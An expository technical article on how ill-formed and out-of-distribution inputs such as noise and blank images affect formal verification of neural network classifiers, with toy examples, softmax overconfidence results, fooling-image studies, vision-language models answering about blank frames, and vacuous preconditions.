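# Ill-formed and out-of-distribution inputs in the analysis of neural networks

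## What it means to verify a claim about a classifier

Researchers in formal verification try to prove statements about what a trained neural network does. Testing runs the network on a finite set of examples and counts the errors, whereas a proof covers every input of a stated kind, including inputs that nobody has collected.

Much of this work concerns image classifiers. These networks accept any array of pixel values, but the claims people care about concern pictures of things. A network processes random static or a blank white frame just as it does a photograph of a stop sign. An input is *ill-formed* if it depicts nothing the task is about, so no label is correct for it. An input is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the training data, whether or not it depicts anything. Analysts usually deal with such inputs by limiting the range of inputs to which a claim applies.

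### The classifier as a function

A classifier for grey images of 10 by 10 pixels takes a list of 100 numbers as input, one brightness value per pixel, and outputs a list of scores, one for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the classification. The input passes through several layers to produce the output. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds them up, and passes the sums through a simple function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once training has set the weights, the classifier is an ordinary mathematical function f, and one can try to prove things about it.

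Raw scores are hard to read, so most classifiers convert them into values between 0 and 1 with the *softmax* function. For scores s₁ to sₘ, the softmax value of label i is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₘ)).

The softmax values add up to 1, and people commonly read them as probabilities. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) defines the *softmax confidence* of a classification as the softmax value of the winning label. With two labels and scores of 2 and 0, the winner has a confidence of about 0.88. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same confidence, because only the differences between scores matter. The formula also divides the total of 1 among the known labels, leaving nothing for "none of these". A high confidence therefore means that one label scored well above the others, and the image may not depict any of them.

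### The form of a property

Nobody can write down mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that this is the reason for training a network in the first place, and that proving a classifier correct outright is therefore unrealistic. What analysts can do is state narrower properties, and nearly all of these have the same form:

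for all x, precondition(x) implies postcondition(f(x)).

A property has a *precondition*, which specifies the inputs it covers, and a *postcondition*, which specifies what the output must be on those inputs. A *counterexample* is an input that meets the precondition but violates the postcondition, and a single one makes the property false.

One of Albarghouthi's examples uses the function f(x) = x + 1 instead of a network. The precondition is x ≤ 0.1 and the postcondition is f(x) ≤ 1. This property is false because x = 0.1 gives f(x) = 1.1. Tightening the precondition to x ≤ 0 makes the property true without changing the function.

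A more serious example is ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network scores every possible advisory and selects the one with the lowest score. The precondition of one property is that the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, while the aircraft carrying the system is fast. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. This precondition is easy to write because each input to the network is a physical quantity such as a distance, an angle or a speed. Preconditions are much harder to write when the inputs are pixels. Simple inequalities, one pair per pixel, can specify that an image is at most slightly brighter or darker than a particular photograph of a dog, but they cannot specify that an image shows a dog.

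### How a verifier answers

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove or disprove such a property by searching for an x for which the precondition holds and the postcondition fails. If it finds one, it reports it as a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, it has proved the property. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, give the field's labels for the two outcomes, SAT for a property with a counterexample (the search problem is satisfiable) and UNSAT for a proven one. They also stress that failing to find a counterexample does not prove the property, because the search may have missed one.

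A third outcome is that the verifier gives no answer, because it runs out of time or its method is too coarse. How often this happens depends on the problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the most recent edition of the annual contest. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These proportions do not carry over to classifiers in general, because the people who propose the benchmarks often filter out the easy cases, and sometimes most of the cases with known counterexamples.

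Of the two definite answers, a counterexample is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can check it by running it through the network. Accepting a proof normally means trusting the tool that produced it, and tools have bugs. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, yet Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one tool, 58 for another and 1 for the winner. One longer-term goal they name is proofs that a separate program could check. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in rounded arithmetic, so the two can disagree on cases very close to the boundary.

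Most verification uses one of two families of methods. The first is *constraint solving*, which translates the network into a logical formula. For each ReLU unit, a statement says that the output equals the input if the input is positive and is zero otherwise. Joining the statements for all units gives a formula that describes the network exactly, provided that the network's operations are built from straight-line pieces, as ReLU is. The analyst adds the precondition and the negation of the postcondition, then runs a solver on the combined formula. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property is proven. The formula grows only in proportion to the network, but solving it can take a long time. Each ReLU can be in one of two states, so a network with k of them has up to 2 to the power k combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these without checking them individually,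 but the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

*Abstract interpretation* instead pushes a whole set of inputs through the layers at once. Athavale and colleagues give the example of a small network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes their sum, the other computes the first minus the second, both apply ReLU, and the output adds the two results. The sum lies between 0 and 2. The difference lies between −1 and 1, so after ReLU it lies between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0 and 3. This bound is safe but too wide, because the sum reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then the difference is 0. The true maximum is 2. Athavale and colleagues track a zonotope, a more flexible shape than plain ranges, but their worked calculation also gives 0 to 3. A bound of 3 cannot prove that the output never exceeds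 2.5, even though this is true, so the method ends with no answer. The usual remedy is to split the problem and bound the parts separately. If the inputs are split by whether the first is larger, each ReLU has a single state in each part and the excess disappears. Repeated splitting is called *branch and bound*, and the best tools in the 2026 contest combine it with fast bounding on graphics processors.

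### Local and global properties

Most properties that verifiers prove about image classifiers are *local*, meaning that they concern only inputs near one given image. The standard one is local robustness, which is defined for an image c that the network labels correctly and a small number ε. The precondition is that no pixel of the input x differs from the same pixel of c by more than ε. The postcondition is that x receives the same label as c. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with 256 levels, an ε of 1/255 lets each pixel change by at most one grey level. Several of the image benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe use values of ε between 1/255 and 8/255.

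One of their networks classifies CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Of the test images, it labels 83.54% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could also prove robustness at a radius of 2/255 for 66.04%. These proofs cover thousands of separate neighbourhoods, but they don't establish what the network does with a new photograph that lies outside all of them.

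A *global* property applies to all inputs. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses the example of fairness, which requires the same output for any two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. Robustness also has a global version, which compares all pairs of nearby inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines it over a box with a lower and an upper bound for every input dimension. For images, that box contains everything from all black to all white. Reasoning about pairs takes a lot of computation. According to Athavale and colleagues, tools for local robustness can handle thousands of neurons, while earlier verifiers for the global, confidence-based version could handle only tens. Their own tool can handle 500 ReLUs.

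Papers use the word "global" differently. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls a network globally robust if it resists perturbations on all *meaningful* inputs, a far smaller set than the whole input space. Below, a global property is one that covers the whole space.

For some networks, it makes sense to verify a property over the whole input space. The contest's cersyve benchmark is built from control tasks in which the network's input is the state of a physical system, described by two to six numbers. The property has to hold at every state within the bounds, which is what an engineer would want. Images are different because there are so many possible pixel arrays and so few of them are pictures. With 10 by 10 pixels and 256 grey levels, there are 256¹⁰⁰ arrays, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰. Even the neighbourhood of one image, in which each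 pixel can change by at most one level, contains about 3¹⁰⁰ arrays, or 5 × 10⁴⁷. Both sets are too large to check one array at a time, so verifiers reason about whole sets of inputs. But the arrays in the neighbourhood all look like the original image, whereas almost all of those in the full space look like static. Albarghouthi makes this point about a property that requires two networks to agree on every input: most combinations of pixels are "meaningless noise", and nobody cares how a network classifies them. A global claim about images is in practice largely a claim about noise, and it tends to fail on those inputs.

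### Four kinds of troublesome input

Noise is only one kind of input that people call "not like the training data". It helps to distinguish four kinds, because they differ in whether they have a correct label and in how far they are from ordinary images.

Ill-formed inputs have no correct label. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) contains a typical test set of such inputs, made up of 5,000 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier with every pixel value drawn at random from a bell curve around mid-brightness.

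Some inputs are meaningful but depict things differently from the training images. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on dogs in front of grass that is then given an image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", so an analyst who discarded this image along with static would lose a case that matters.

Whether an input is ill-formed depends on the task as well as the pixels, which makes images from unseen classes a border case. The same 2026 paper separately tests its CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of flowers, fruit and household items. These are good pictures, but none of the ten labels is right for them, so for a claim about those labels they are equivalent to noise. For a car that must stop for any obstacle, however, a household item on the road is a meaningful input.

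Adversarially perturbed inputs are ordinary images that someone has altered slightly to change the classifier's output without changing the correct label. They can also stay close to the training data in pixel space, as *TASTE* (2026) notes, so a check for out-of-distribution inputs may well accept them. Local robustness concerns these inputs.

The fourth kind is damage from a sensor fault. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions cameras that produce blurred images and mountings that degrade and let the sensor vibrate. Whether the input is ill-formed depends on how severe the damage is. A slightly blurred image of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but a white frame from a failed camera is ill-formed.

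The literature on detecting out-of-distribution inputs uses different categories. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) groups changed backgrounds, sensor characteristics and adversarial perturbations as "covariate shift". *COOkeD* (2025) follows the convention that only new classes count as out-of-distribution, so a known object in odd lighting counts as normal. Two detectors with the same reported success rate may therefore have solved quite different problems. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of systems that monitor a network in use, observes that a monitor's ability to catch errors can vary with the kind of threat, and recommends testing against each kind the safety analysis identifies.

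### Two senses of "semantic"

Some verification papers call any property of a network's inputs and outputs "semantic". The usage comes from the study of programming languages, where the semantics of a program is the function it computes, not the text of its code. Xie and colleagues use this definition, which makes local robustness a semantic property even though it compares only pixel values and labels. In the detection literature, "semantic shift" usually means that new classes have appeared.

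Here a *semantic claim* is one that relates the network's output to what the image shows. The standard example is "If there is a stop sign in view, the car brakes." Xie and colleagues use a version of it and explain that it is hard to verify in the usual way, because writing its precondition in terms of pixels would require capturing the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign. Such a precondition would already be a stop-sign detector, so there would be no need to train one.

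## Why noise and blank images break claims about meaning

An analyst who cannot define a truck in pixels could instead try to prove a claim about trucks over the whole input space. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, considered this for a classifier of animals and vehicles and judged the requirement too strong. Attempts to verify the network's behaviour on pixel arrays that show nothing typically failed without producing a useful counterexample. Xie and colleagues make the same complaint about global properties in general, because the counterexamples are often out of distribution and therefore "of little value". The cause lies partly in how classifiers are built and trained and partly in how a verifier searches.

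### A label for every array

A classifier always outputs the highest-scoring label, so one whose classes are truck, cat and ship cannot output "none of these". Apart from exact ties, it assigns every possible pixel array, including static, one of the three labels.

Training has little influence on which label static gets. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a collection of labelled pictures, and only those pictures count toward the error. Two sets of weights that give the same outputs on all the pictures have the same training error, even if one labels most static "truck" and the other labels it "cat".

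Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the difference either, because test sets also consist of pictures. A verifier also searches inputs that aren't pictures, and if the precondition doesn't restrict what the image shows, almost all the candidates are inputs for which training never constrained the output.

A toy classifier is small enough to check by hand. Its images have 2 by 2 pixels, listed in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Each class has four weights. Its score is each weight times the matching pixel, added up, with no constant term:

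- truck: (2, 2, −1, 0)
- cat: (1, −1, 1, 0)
- ship: (0, 0, 1, 1)

Suppose trucks in this toy world are bright at the top and dark at the bottom, so (1, 1, 0, 0) is a typical truck.

| Image | Truck | Cat | Ship | Softmax value of "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical truck (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| The same truck at half brightness | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.79 |
| White (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
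| Black (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 (a tie) |
| White at three times the brightness (3, 3, 3, 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0.95 |

The white image gets the label "truck" with a confidence of 0.67. The truck weights raise the truck score for brightness in the top row and lower it for brightness at the bottom left, but for a white image the decrease is too small to cancel the increase.

A fourth output for "none of these" could reject the white image without also rejecting a dim truck only if its score depended on the image. Someone would have to train that output on images that show nothing. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the traditional version, an extra output with a constant score. In the toy classifier, a constant of 3.5 would exceed the white image's truck score of 3, but it would also exceed the half-brightness truck's score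 of 2. With any constant low enough for the classifier to label the dim truck correctly, it would also label the white image a truck.

### Which way the claim runs

Whether a white image labelled "truck" matters depends on what the analyst wants to prove. To check that the network outputs "truck" for the right reasons, Mangal and colleagues wrote the claim that if the output is "truck", wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. They wrote 522 such comparisons for ten classes, 72 of them for trucks.

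The white image meets the precondition of this claim, which concerns only the label. It shows neither wheels nor ears, so wheels are not more present than ears, and the claim is false. A formal check needs a number for how present something is, which Mangal and colleagues take from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that converts both images and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers). The more closely an image's vector aligns with the vector for "wheels", the more strongly wheels count as present. On a white image, the values for wheels and ears will differ slightly for no meaningful reason, so this image may pass. But a verifier can search the whole input space for an array that is labeled "truck" and scores higher for ears than for wheels.

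The claim that the car brakes if a stop sign is present applies only to images that contain a stop sign. White images and static contain none, so the car may brake or accelerate on them without violating the claim.

An image that shows nothing can violate a conditional claim only if it meets the claim's precondition. It can do so if the precondition mentions only the network's output, or if it says that something is absent, as in "if there is no stop sign, the car does not brake". Rephrasing the original claim as "if wheels are not more present than ears, the output is not truck" doesn't help, because the two are logically equivalent and the white image still violates both.

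The stop-sign claim has this protection only if "a stop sign is present" means what a person would mean by it. A verifier can't use that meaning, so Xie and colleagues replace it with the output of a second network, g, which is "yes" or "no". The claim becomes "if g(x) is 'yes', then f(x) is 'decelerate'". Unlike the truck classifier, g can reject static by outputting "no". But g also learned from pictures, and nothing guarantees that it outputs "no" for every array that isn't a picture. In the 2 by 2 world, a detector that outputs "yes" whenever the top two pixels add up to more than 1.5 would output "yes" for the white image. If the driving network then outputs "accelerate", the white image is a counterexample to the claim, even though it contains no stop sign.

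CLIP's concept scores have a similar weakness. Mangal and colleagues treat an image as containing a concept if that concept scores higher than a list of others. Some concept always scores highest, even for static, so a precondition such as "the image contains wheels" can hold for an array that depicts nothing.

### How confident a network can be about nothing

The network can be highly confident on these counterexamples, which makes them harder to dismiss. In the toy classifier, the confidence is 0.67 for the white image and 0.96 for the real truck. But tripling the brightness of the white image triples all its scores, so the truck's lead over the ship grows from 1 to 3 and its lead over the cat from 2 to 6. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence rises to 0.95, and at ten times the original brightness it reaches 0.99995.

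*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that nearly every ReLU network behaves like this. Since ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the network divides its input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, much as in the toy classifier. Multiplying almost any input x by a growing number α moves the point αx outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot re-enter it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

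From there on, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes are tied for the highest rate, one class pulls ahead by a margin that grows without limit. For that class k,

exp(f_k(αx)) / (exp(f₁(αx)) + … + exp(f_K(αx))) → 1 as α → ∞,

where K is the number of classes. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network for which this fails. A common way to reduce overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant before applying softmax. Here that only means that α has to be larger.

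The theorem depends on scaling the input x without limit, but brightness has a maximum, so αx soon stops being a valid image as α grows. Hein and colleagues say that the result does not directly apply to images for this reason. In the toy classifier, no array with pixel values between 0 and 1 gets a confidence for "truck" above 0.96, the typical truck's confidence.

They therefore measured how much of the effect remains in practice. They looked for the smallest scaling factor α at which a network reached 99.9% confidence on uniform random noise. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Most inputs scaled like this are not valid images. But when the researchers clipped out-of-range values to the nearest valid ones, the networks still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images a confidence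 above 95%, depending on the dataset. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 pushes about 88% of its values past the maximum, so clipping it leaves an almost white image.

Unscaled noise gives less extreme results. Hein and colleagues made smoothed noise images within the valid pixel range and averaged each network's confidence in its top label. The average was 0.46 for the MNIST network and 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 on real test images. A confidence threshold would catch much of this noise for MNIST, but far less for CIFAR-10. They then searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that would raise the confidence. The average rose to 1.000 for both networks, and the images still looked like noise. A verifier is closer to the second experiment than to the first, since it also searches for an input that meets a given condition.

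### Fooling images and rubbish examples

The confidence of neural networks on meaningless images drew wide attention in December 2014. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) looked for images that people cannot recognise but that a network labels with near certainty. They used AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits.

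Their search used an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best image so far for every class, picked one at random, altered it, and checked whether the altered image beat the current best for any class. One version started from random static and changed individual pixels. A second built images from simple mathematical patterns, which produced regular shapes and repetition.

On MNIST, fewer than 50 rounds of pixel changes produced unrecognisable images that the network classified as each digit with 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder, with a median confidence across classes of only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The pattern-based version reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of those images contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. They are a milder case than static, because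 a person who knows the label can often see which feature led to it.

Nguyen and colleagues hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but they often got unrecognisable ones that a classifier still labelled with high confidence. Their leading explanation is that a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. The region on one side of a boundary can be far larger than the part the training pictures occupy, and an image deep inside the region can get high confidence even if it resembles none of them.

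They also tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training set under a new "fooling images" class, retraining the network and searching again. For MNIST this did not help even after 15 repetitions, with the new class making up a quarter of the training set. For ImageNet the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also labelled 45 of 70 recognisable pattern-based images as fooling images. It seems to have learned what images from that generator look like, rather than how to tell when an image shows nothing.

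Goodfellow and colleagues thought the task didn't require an evolutionary search. They use the term "rubbish class" example for a degenerate input that a person would put in none of the classes. They made theirs by drawing every pixel at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted it as an error if any class got a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Error rate on random inputs | Average confidence when wrong |
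|---|---|---|
| Deep network, MNIST, softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| The same with a separate yes/no output per digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Single-layer softmax classifier, MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The MNIST figures come from 10,000 random inputs and the CIFAR-10 figure from 1,000. With separate yes/no outputs, all ten can be low at once, so the classifier is not forced to choose a class. The error rate falls, but only to 68%, so the missing "none of these" label explains only part of the problem. The single-layer classifier has the problem too, which fits the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that the cause is roughly linear behaviour far from the data rather than depth.

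These numbers probably overstate how confident networks are on noise that forms a valid image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about two thirds of the values drawn from that bell curve are out of range. Larger values produce higher confidence, for a reason Hein and colleagues later proved. On noise within the range, their own MNIST network had an average confidence of only 0.46. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different networks and different noise.

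The labels were also very uneven. Of the random inputs that fooled the CIFAR-10 network, 49.7% were classified as frogs and none as trucks, ships, horses, cars or aeroplanes. Testing a claim about trucks on that sample would have revealed no violation. Goodfellow and colleagues then took one small step from a random input in the direction that most increases the score of a chosen class. This produced a "truck" every time and an "aeroplane", the hardest class, in 24.7% of attempts. Finding no counterexamples in a random sample of static is therefore very weak evidence that a directed search, such as a verifier's, will find none.

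### Multimodal models and blank images

Multimodal models can now label images too, and because they take an image and a question and answer in words, they can reply that the image is blank. Test sets for ordinary classifiers have included blank images for years. *In or Out?*, a 2023 paper on evaluating ImageNet classifiers, provides 17 "unit tests" of 400 images each, including all-black, all-white and single-colour images and several kinds of noise. There are now measurements for multimodal models as well.

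In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 1,000 questions about medical scans, documents, video frames and other images. They asked each question with the right image, an all-black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image from a different field. When given black images, the standard version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73.9% of the questions as if it had seen the evidence. For example, when shown a black frame and asked where the colon was most prominent, it named the upper right quadrant.

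The true rate is probably lower, because the language model that judged the answers flagged too many. When people checked a sample of 420, they found that it had caught about 96% of the real cases, but only about 60% of the answers it flagged were real cases. Larger models had lower rates. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate for the three kinds of invalid image combined was 45.0% at 7 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion.

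Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to training. The standard training loss covers only questions paired with their own images, so it does not depend on what the model outputs for a black frame. They suggest that the model fills in the image that the question makes most likely. The loss also penalises a model only weakly for ignoring the image. The penalty equals the information that the image adds to the question, which can be small. For 46.1% of their questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without seeing the image.

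Their retraining experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model test this account directly. On a separate set of questions, the standard model answered 72.4% of black images as if they showed something.

| Added training examples | Rate on black images | Rate on wrong images of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% |
| Right images, plus black images with a refusal | 0% | 91.6% |
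| Refusals of unanswerable questions about right images | 91.2% | 72.0% |
| Right, black and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% |

More training on good images made the model worse on black ones. Adding black images to the training data fixed its behaviour on black images but on almost nothing else, and learning to refuse unanswerable questions did not carry over to blank frames. As with the retrained MNIST network, the training examples mainly affected behaviour on similar inputs, so other meaningless inputs need their own examples. In the main test of the broad retraining, a version of the full method cut the rate on black images to 0.4%, but raised the share of valid images that the model refused to answer about from 2.6% to 14.8%.

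A prompt can reintroduce the forced choice. When Ahmed and colleagues told the standard model to answer directly, its failure rate over all invalid images doubled from 44.7% to 89.9%. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gives examples with a similar instruction. The researchers supplied no image, asked which of four things was visible in it, and requested a single phrase. GPT-5 in its thinking mode chose a person's arm, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a purple and white striped wall. These are single answers, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

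*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models describe images they were never given, using visual questions in 20 categories with the images removed. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models tested described details of the absent image more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the kind of instructions that evaluators commonly use raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models. These figures cannot replace a test on blank frames, because a model could in principle detect a missing image from the format of the request alone.

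Noise has been studied less. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) tested models on random noise, using questions whose correct answer was "no". The models did well when asked whether an object was present. Their performance dropped by 59% to 60% on average when the questions were about the visual context or hypothetical changes to the scene. A model that correctly says there is no dog in the noise may still accept a question that assumes there is one.

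### Whether these failures are faults

Xie and colleagues set such counterexamples aside because people do not typically expect a network to process out-of-distribution inputs. Hein and colleagues, however, call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier. If a car's camera fails and delivers a white frame, low confidence would let the car fall back on its other sensors. A diagnostic system with low confidence could likewise pass the case to a doctor. Nguyen and colleagues add that an attacker might get past a face-recognition camera with a pattern that bystanders would not recognise as an attack.

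Goodfellow and colleagues say what the right output would be. A softmax classifier should spread its probability almost evenly over the classes, and separate yes/no outputs should all be close to zero. Some networks do this. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit responds strongly only to inputs near one stored point, and its response fades to nothing with distance. Far from all the stored points, every class has a score near zero, so the softmax values are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues give the distance at which this is certain. If r is the distance from the input to the nearest training image, every softmax value is within ε of 1/K once

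r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where γ sets how quickly the units fade and A measures how much the weights of any two classes can differ. An RBF network also made no errors at all on the random inputs of Goodfellow and colleagues.

RBF networks are poor at recognising objects, which is why they have not replaced ReLU networks. Their units fail when an object moves or changes shape, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks on the same principle, the ones that resisted adversarial changes had high error even on their training data. The demand for low confidence is therefore reasonable and mathematically possible, but it is in tension with what makes current networks accurate. Training an ordinary network to be unsure on noise is a compromise, discussed below with other ways of handling such inputs.

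The claim about wheels and ears would still be false for a network that met the demand. Suppose the toy classifier gave the white image softmax values of 0.34 for truck and 0.33 each for cat and ship. That is about as unsure as a classifier can be, but "truck" still has the highest value, so the image meets the precondition and has no wheels. An analyst would have to state and prove low confidence on meaningless images as a separate property. Its precondition would be that the image depicts nothing, which is no easier to write in terms of pixels than the precondition that it shows a truck.

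## How an input precondition changes what is proved

A white image counts against the claim about trucks only because it meets the claim's precondition. The analyst can exclude white frames and static by replacing "for all x, Q(f(x))" with "for all x that meet P, Q(f(x))", where f is the network, Q is the postcondition and P is a precondition that those inputs do not meet. The new property is easier to prove, but a proof or a counterexample then has different implications.

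### When a result carries over to the intended inputs

Let D be the set of inputs on which the analyst wants the network to satisfy the postcondition, such as every picture a car's front camera could take of a real road. A verifier determines whether the network violates the postcondition anywhere in P, the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition. How much the analyst can conclude about D from the verifier's result depends on how P and D overlap.

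| P compared with D | After a proof | After a counterexample | Example of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P contains D | The claim holds on all of D | It may lie outside D, which makes it spurious | Every pixel array |
| P lies inside D | The claim may still fail on the rest of D | It is a real failure | Arrays within 1/255 per pixel of one road photograph |
| P and D partly overlap | The claim may still fail on the part of D outside P | It may be spurious | Arrays for which a second network outputs "stop sign" |

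The 2 by 2 classifier can illustrate all three rows because its world is simple enough that we can define D. Suppose a truck is any image whose top two pixels have brightness of at least 0.5 and whose bottom two have at most 0.2. The claim that every truck gets the label "truck" is true, because on these images the truck score is at least 1.8, the cat score at most 0.7 and the ship score at most 0.4.

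If P requires only that the top two pixels are at least 0.5, it contains D, but it also contains (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), grey above white, which the network labels "ship". This counterexample is spurious because the image isn't a truck. If P admits only arrays within 0.1 per pixel of the typical truck (1, 1, 0, 0), it lies inside D and the property is true, but the proof doesn't cover the truck at half brightness. If P requires that the four pixels add up to at least 2, it excludes the half-brightness truck and admits (0, 0, 1, 1), a spurious counterexample that the network labels "ship".

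Nobody can write down D for photographs, so an analyst usually can't prove which row applies. Only the whole input space is certain to contain D. For any other P, examples can only rule rows out. One road photograph outside P shows that P doesn't contain D, and one array of static inside P shows that P doesn't lie inside D.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, aim for the first row. Their property covers meaningless noise as well as meaningful images, because restricting it would require a formal description of the meaningful ones, which generally doesn't exist. They present the whole space as a safe over-approximation of the meaningful part. However, they require the network to classify the input with high confidence, so a photograph it classifies with low confidence lies outside P. Their P therefore belongs in the third row when compared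 with the set of all meaningful images.

Local robustness belongs in the second row. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that the regions verifiers can certify around individual data points are too small to cover test images.

### Narrowing a precondition until nothing is left

Removing inputs from the precondition P can make a false property true but never a true one false, because any counterexample in the smaller set was also in the larger one. An analyst who keeps narrowing P will eventually get a true property, at the latest when no input meets P and so none can violate the postcondition.

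Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen limit robustness to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence, defined as the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. They call a network robust at threshold δ if a given kind of change never alters a label with a confidence of at least δ. Without a threshold, every non-trivial classifier fails, because some inputs lie right next to a boundary between classes. Raising δ makes the property easier to satisfy because it covers fewer inputs. They look for the smallest δ at which the property holds.

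In the toy classifier, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 can reduce the truck's lead over the ship by at most 0.7 and its lead over the cat by at most 0.6. For images labelled "truck", the property is therefore true at any threshold above 0.7 and false below 0.7. For example, the image (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.31) has a lead of 0.69, and its label can change to "ship". The largest lead of any valid image is 4, for the typical truck. At a threshold of 5, no image qualifies, so the property holds *vacuously* for any change, even swapping the top and bottom rows.

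Hardware engineers have known this problem for decades. They use *model checkers*, programs that examine every state a design can reach to check it against a specification. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the standard example, "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never produces a request satisfies this vacuously. They quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Each vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

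To detect vacuity, a tool changes the specification and checks it again. For example, if "an acknowledgment follows" becomes "something impossible follows", the specification can pass only if there are no requests. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) does this more directly, with a new formula stating that the precondition never occurs. According to *LASA* (2025), a paper on verifying chips, a vacuity check requires roughly one ordinary check for each part of the specification, although it can be much harder when the same part appears several times. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checking as a standard step in commercial model checkers.

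The common language for neural network verifiers doesn't provide for checking whether a precondition can be satisfied. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a list of assertions about the inputs and outputs of one or more networks, and a counterexample must satisfy all of them at once. The precondition and the negated postcondition are both ordinary assertions, and the format doesn't mark which is which. If the precondition is impossible, the correct answer is "unsatisfiable", the same as for a genuine proof. An individual tool might still test for an impossible precondition and warn the user, but the format has no separate answer for this case.

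To check that some input meets the precondition, the analyst can delete the assertion about the postcondition and run the same solver on the rest. The solver should now return an input. If it still reports "unsatisfiable", no input meets the precondition. Local robustness doesn't need this check, because the original image always meets its own precondition. The risk of an unsatisfiable precondition is greater when the precondition depends on a network's output, because nobody can tell just by reading it whether any input meets it.

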